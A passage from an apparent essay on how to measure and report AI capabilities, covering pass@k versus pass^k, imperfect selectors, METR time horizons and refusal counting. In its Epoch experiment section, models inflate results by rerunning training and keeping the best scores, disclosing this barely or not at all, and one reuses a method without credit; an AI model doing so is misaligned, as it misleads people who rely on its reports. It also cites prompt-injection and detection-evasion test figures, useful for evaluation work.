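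A solver with a computer can make its own selector, as with the number below 55. The tester can then make the search too large by replacing 55 with the 200th Fibonacci number, which has 42 digits. Someone who sees the pattern can still answer with the 199th, but they might have guessed the pattern from small cases without knowing why it holds. To test for that, the tester can change the algorithm so that each division rounds to the nearest whole number instead of rounding down. Fibonacci numbers are then no longer the slowest. The pair 99 and 70 takes six divisions, whereas no two consecutive Fibonacci numbers below 100 take more than five. With ordinary division, the smaller number in a Fibonacci pair goes into the larger only once, which shrinks the numbers as slowly as possible. Someone who knows this can see that rounding to the nearest whole number might break the pattern, because it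 often changes how the numbers shrink.

A solver could also search for this answer by simulating the new algorithm on small numbers. But without the tester's feedback, it needs its own way to judge candidates correctly on cases it has not seen. Building such a selector for a changed problem requires knowing a good deal about how the problem's parts depend on each other. On an ability-based account, a solver that can build one for a wide range of changes has much of what understanding requires, even if it reaches each answer by trial and error. De Regt would still want the solver to see in general terms what the outcome will be before it runs the simulation.

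Limiting attempts and feedback does not rule out a search that took place before the test. Once a set of questions is public, developers can train a model on them, and it may then answer correctly on the first attempt without feedback. The tester has to keep writing new questions that change what the right answer depends on as well as the wording.

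## What capability assessments should measure and report

New questions show whether a skill carries over to unfamiliar cases, but not every assessment needs to establish that. A security agency may only want to know whether a model can ever break into a certain kind of network, even if it takes a thousand tries. A hospital that wants a model to draft letters to patients needs nearly all of them to be right. A model can do very well by one of these standards and badly by the other.

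### Three questions and their measures

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Can the system ever produce this result? | pass@k, with k as large as the user's attempt budget |
| Will it produce the result reliably? | pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed |
| Will the skill carry over to new cases? | The success rate on new problems of the kind the user cares about |

With independent attempts at one problem, each with success rate p, the second measure is

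pass^k = p^k

A solver that is right 2% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts, so a user who can recognise the right answer will almost certainly get it. A solver that is right 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of ten successes in a row. To have a 90% chance of ten in a row, it would need to be right about 99% of the time.

Over a set of problems, pass^k also depends on how the failures are distributed. A model with a 90% chance of solving each problem has a pass^10 of 35%. A model that always solves nine problems out of ten and never solves the tenth has the same average success rate, but its pass^10 is 90%. It is also easier to work with, because users can learn which problems not to give it.

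Real systems fall somewhere in between. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the research organisation METR, reports how well AI agents do on software tasks. On tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on each mixed task, its pass@10 would be 67% and its pass^10 would be 33%. An agent with a 50% chance on every task would have the same average success rate, but its pass^10 would be only 0.1%.

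Assessments should be cautious about reporting that a system "always" solves a task when it has made only a few attempts. METR now runs each task six times, and an agent with a 90% chance of solving a task will succeed all six times more often than not. An assessor needs 299 successes without a failure to be 95% confident that a solver is right at least 99% of the time.

More attempts at the same problems do not answer the third question, because a thousand attempts at each of ten problems give a precise picture of those ten and very little evidence about an eleventh. METR (2026) accounts for this in its margins of error by recalculating its results many times from random samples of its data, drawing first groups of related tasks, then tasks within each group, and then attempts at each task. Resampling only the attempts would ignore the possibility that other tasks would have been harder.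 METR also weights each task by one over the square root of its group's size, so 16 related tasks count as much as four unrelated ones.

Scores can fall sharply on new problems. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on a cybersecurity benchmark but 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. The model could have remembered published flaws, or the new problems could be harder. Finding out which would require testing it on new flaws that are as difficult as the old ones. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, although two of them top Epoch's index combining many benchmarks.

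### How the selector decides which figure matters

Suppose a model correctly repairs a certain kind of software fault 2% of the time. A programmer who has a perfect set of tests and lets the model make 200 attempts will get a correct repair 98% of the time. Another programmer judges the repairs by reading them, and accepts 90% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones. By the formula for imperfect verifiers, this programmer ends up with a correct repair only 27% of the time. A third, who installs the first repair without checking it, gets a correct one 2% of the time. An evaluator who publishes only the 98% figure leaves out the results the other two programmers would get.

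Benchmarks often supply a test that users don't have. METR found that agents do substantially worse when it scores their work as a whole instead of with an algorithm. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* notes that evaluations of AI research are limited to narrow tasks with easily verified results. In its two case studies, agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results.

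The user must also be able to afford the failures. A bad repair on a test copy of a program costs very little, but nobody can unsend an email to 10,000 customers. Suppose each failure has a probability d of ending the whole effort, for instance because it alerts the defenders of a network. Even with unlimited attempts, the probability of eventual success is then

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance of eventually succeeding is 67% when one failure in 100 ends the effort and 17% when one in ten does. If every failure ends it, only the first attempt counts and the chance is 2%. The formula has the same form as the ceiling for an imperfect verifier, because an irreversible failure stops a search just as accepting a wrong answer does.

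### Why risk assessments count lucky successes

Risk assessors are right to count a success achieved without understanding, provided that someone could repeat it outside the laboratory, because the result is the same either way. For example, a thief can steal a bicycle by trying every code on its lock without understanding how locks work.

OpenAI defines its threshold for "Critical" cybersecurity capability by the results a model can achieve, regardless of how it reaches them. A model can meet the threshold by finding previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and developing working attacks on them without human help, or by devising and carrying out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra was the company's first model to reach this level.

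Generate-and-select works well for cyberattacks because attackers can often test each candidate on their own copy of the software and see whether it works, without alerting anyone. The right measure is then pass@k, with k set to the number of attempts an attacker's budget would allow.

Measuring whether any of many attempts succeeds is less suitable for some risks than for others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Such a person may have no safe or quick way to tell good instructions from bad ones, so one correct answer among 50 would help them much less than it would help an expert. For users who can't identify the correct answer, the risk depends mainly on how reliable the model is.

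Failures alone are weak evidence that a model can't do something. After 100 failures in 100 attempts, the model's true success rate could still be almost 3%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a user with 200 attempts would have a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. To be 95% confident that this user's chance is below 10%, an assessor needs about 5,700 failures in a row. According to FutureSearch, Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both of its critical levels for machine-learning research as "not reached". The reassurance such a verdict offers depends on how many attempts the model had and how much help it was given.

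A more practical approach is to make successes common enough to observe. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as a malicious user could. For cybersecurity they used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system and recover a hidden piece of text. Checking for that text is a dependable way to select successful attempts during training. An ability that would otherwise appear once in thousands of attempts may become frequent after such training, as it did for Qu's small model. The British government's AI Security Institute has also tested models on 95 capture-the-flag tasks and compared them by average pass rate.

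Assessments of safeguards should measure whether they hold in every attempt, because a single failure can cause harm. In one of its tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lets an attacker adapt its requests over a conversation and counts the defence as successful only if the model avoids giving unsafe help in all n attempts. This is the equivalent of pass^k for a safeguard.

In another test, which OpenAI reports as an average per query, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads while working. Astra resisted 99.79% of the time, up from 96.23%. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 330 attempts for an even chance of getting through at least once, compared with 18 before. That is a big improvement, but software can easily make 330 attempts. Real attackers could also need fewer by concentrating on the attacks that come closest to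 working.

### How current assessments handle attempts

METR's main measure, the time horizon, includes a level of reliability in its definition. METR first estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, and then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time. If t is the task length, h the 50% horizon and β a number describing how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, the curve is

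P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Once METR has fitted the curve, it can calculate a horizon for any success rate. If an agent has a 50% horizon of five hours and an 80% horizon of one hour, its 99% horizon on the same curve is only 87 seconds. METR does not report 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

Time-horizon estimates are uncertain even at a 50% success rate. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a horizon of about 4.9 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours. Metavert considers the 80% horizon more useful for deciding how much work to give an agent without reviewing it.

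METR's estimates of how long tasks take people also involve selection, because for most tasks METR averages only the times of those who succeeded. If many people fail, a task can look easier than it is. METR nevertheless thinks its estimates are probably too long overall, because the people it hires know less about a project than the project's regular staff.

METR also looks for runs in which an agent passed the automatic test without properly doing the task, which are in effect the selector's false acceptances. Software flags suspicious runs, and several people review them. But METR's older set of tasks has become too easy, and METR warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

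Anthropic averaged Claude Fable 5's coding scores over five trials at maximum effort, according to Digital Applied (2026). This average estimates the per-attempt success rate, not pass@5. Scores also depend on the effort setting, and on one coding benchmark Fable 5's score rose from about 11.5% at low effort to 30.9% at maximum effort. A single attempt at maximum effort may involve much internal trial and error, so the number of attempts can understate the amount of search.

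Cost is a better guide to the total amount of search. ARC Prize reports cost per task alongside its scores. OpenAI's o3 needed about 170 times as many samples to gain 12 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 matched or exceeded Fable 5 on agentic coding benchmarks at roughly half the cost per task, so any gain did not come from spending more.

METR has also proposed an "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder describes as the budget at which a person and an AI system achieve the same improvement. The AI is cheaper below that budget and the person is cheaper above it. This measure includes the cost of search, so a success after many attempts is impressive only if the attempts were cheap enough.

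Whether partial success counts can change a score more than a new model would. The *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that, on a benchmark of legal work, Mythos 5 met an average of 92.0% of the criteria but met every criterion on only 16.91% of the tasks. If a model had an independent 92% chance of meeting each criterion, it would meet all of them on about 17% of tasks with 21 criteria each. A lawyer who has to find the remaining errors may care more about the lower figure.

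The other choice is how to count refusals. Fable 5's safeguards made it refuse many of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports a score of 93.18% when another Claude model answered the questions Fable refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The first score measures the two models together, and the second measures what a user gets from Fable alone. Harding and Sharadin would want to know Fable's success rate on the questions it attempted, which neither score gives.

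Averages can also hide information that matters for risk. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success rates of 100% on simulated network attacks and 52% on evasion. If Astra has a 52% chance of evading detection in every situation, an attacker who needs it to do so three times in a row will succeed only 14% of the time. If it always succeeds in about half of the situations and fails in the rest, an attacker who knows where it succeeds can rely on it in those situations.

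### The Epoch experiment

More attempts help only if the selector measures the right thing. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a new method for training language models. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on GPUs, the chips used for AI training, but no internet access. Epoch compared their methods with a recently published human-designed method that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

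On a generous count, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it made training much slower, and after Epoch adjusted for this and left out the improvements that broke the rules, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from older methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models had also inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs, whose scores varied by chance, and using the best ones. The best of ten such runs will typically score about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, even if the method does nothing. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model), but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol did not mention its reruns. An evaluator can correct for this by running the chosen method again several times and reporting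 the average of the new runs.

Two newer models had probably seen the human method during training. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding it, without acknowledging the source. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up after several experiments went badly. Neither matched the original result, so Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both still bottlenecks.

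The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the human method was also selected for its success. Researchers try many training methods and mostly publish the ones that work. A human team with the same computing time and no access to the paper might also have failed to match the published method. Testing such a team would show how much of the gap is due to the models and how much to comparing them with an unusually good method. The misleading write-ups would still be a problem for anyone relying on the research.

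### Why no single result settles general ability

The experiment covered only one method, so it doesn't show that these models are poor researchers in general. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) explain why generalizing this way is risky. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in an environment, and it is more general the more kinds of goals and environments it covers. There are a great many kinds of both and no neutral way to weigh them against each other, so two equally reasonable scoring systems can rank the same minds differently.

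People's strengths and weaknesses tend to come in familiar combinations, so we can learn about one ability by testing another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence" because it can combine superhuman performance with mistakes that few people would make. A person with a high IQ score may also have broader abilities, but a language model can get the same score without them. Mancoridis and colleagues make a similar point about school exams.

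The argument applies equally to failures. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot, but it may still be very good at recognising objects. People fall for optical illusions, and nobody takes this as proof that they lack general intelligence.

This argument only rules out judging general ability from one failure or a few similar ones, though someone could misuse it to explain away every failure. KataGo's trouble with ring-shaped groups does not make it a weak Go player, but it matters a great deal to anyone relying on KataGo against an opponent who knows how to exploit it. Failures across many different kinds of problem do count against general ability, because generality depends on how many goals and environments a system can handle.

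Scores are also hard to compare. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, as degrees Celsius do for temperature. The value of a one-point gain depends on what the user needs. Raising a success rate from 1% to 2% halves the average number of attempts needed by a user with a good selector, but leaves the model useless to someone who needs ten successes in a row. Raising it from 90% to 91% hardly helps the user with the selector, but raises the chance of ten successes in a row from 35% to 39%.

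### What to report

With the following information, readers can work out the figures that fit their own use:

- *Attempts:* how many the system made at each problem, at what effort setting, and how many runs the evaluators discarded.
- *Successes:* the number for each problem as well as the average, so that readers can estimate both pass@k and pass^k.
- *Chance rate:* how often a blind guesser or a simple program would pass with the same number of attempts.
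- *Selector and its error rates:* who or what chose the answer, how often it accepts wrong answers and rejects correct ones, and whether users would have it too.
- *Cost:* the total for all attempts, including failures and checking. If an attempt costs $3 and works 2% of the time, a success costs $150 on average, and a person who takes ten minutes to check each candidate will spend more than eight hours per success.
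- *Problems tried and failed:* the complete list, preferably published before testing starts, with refusals counted separately.
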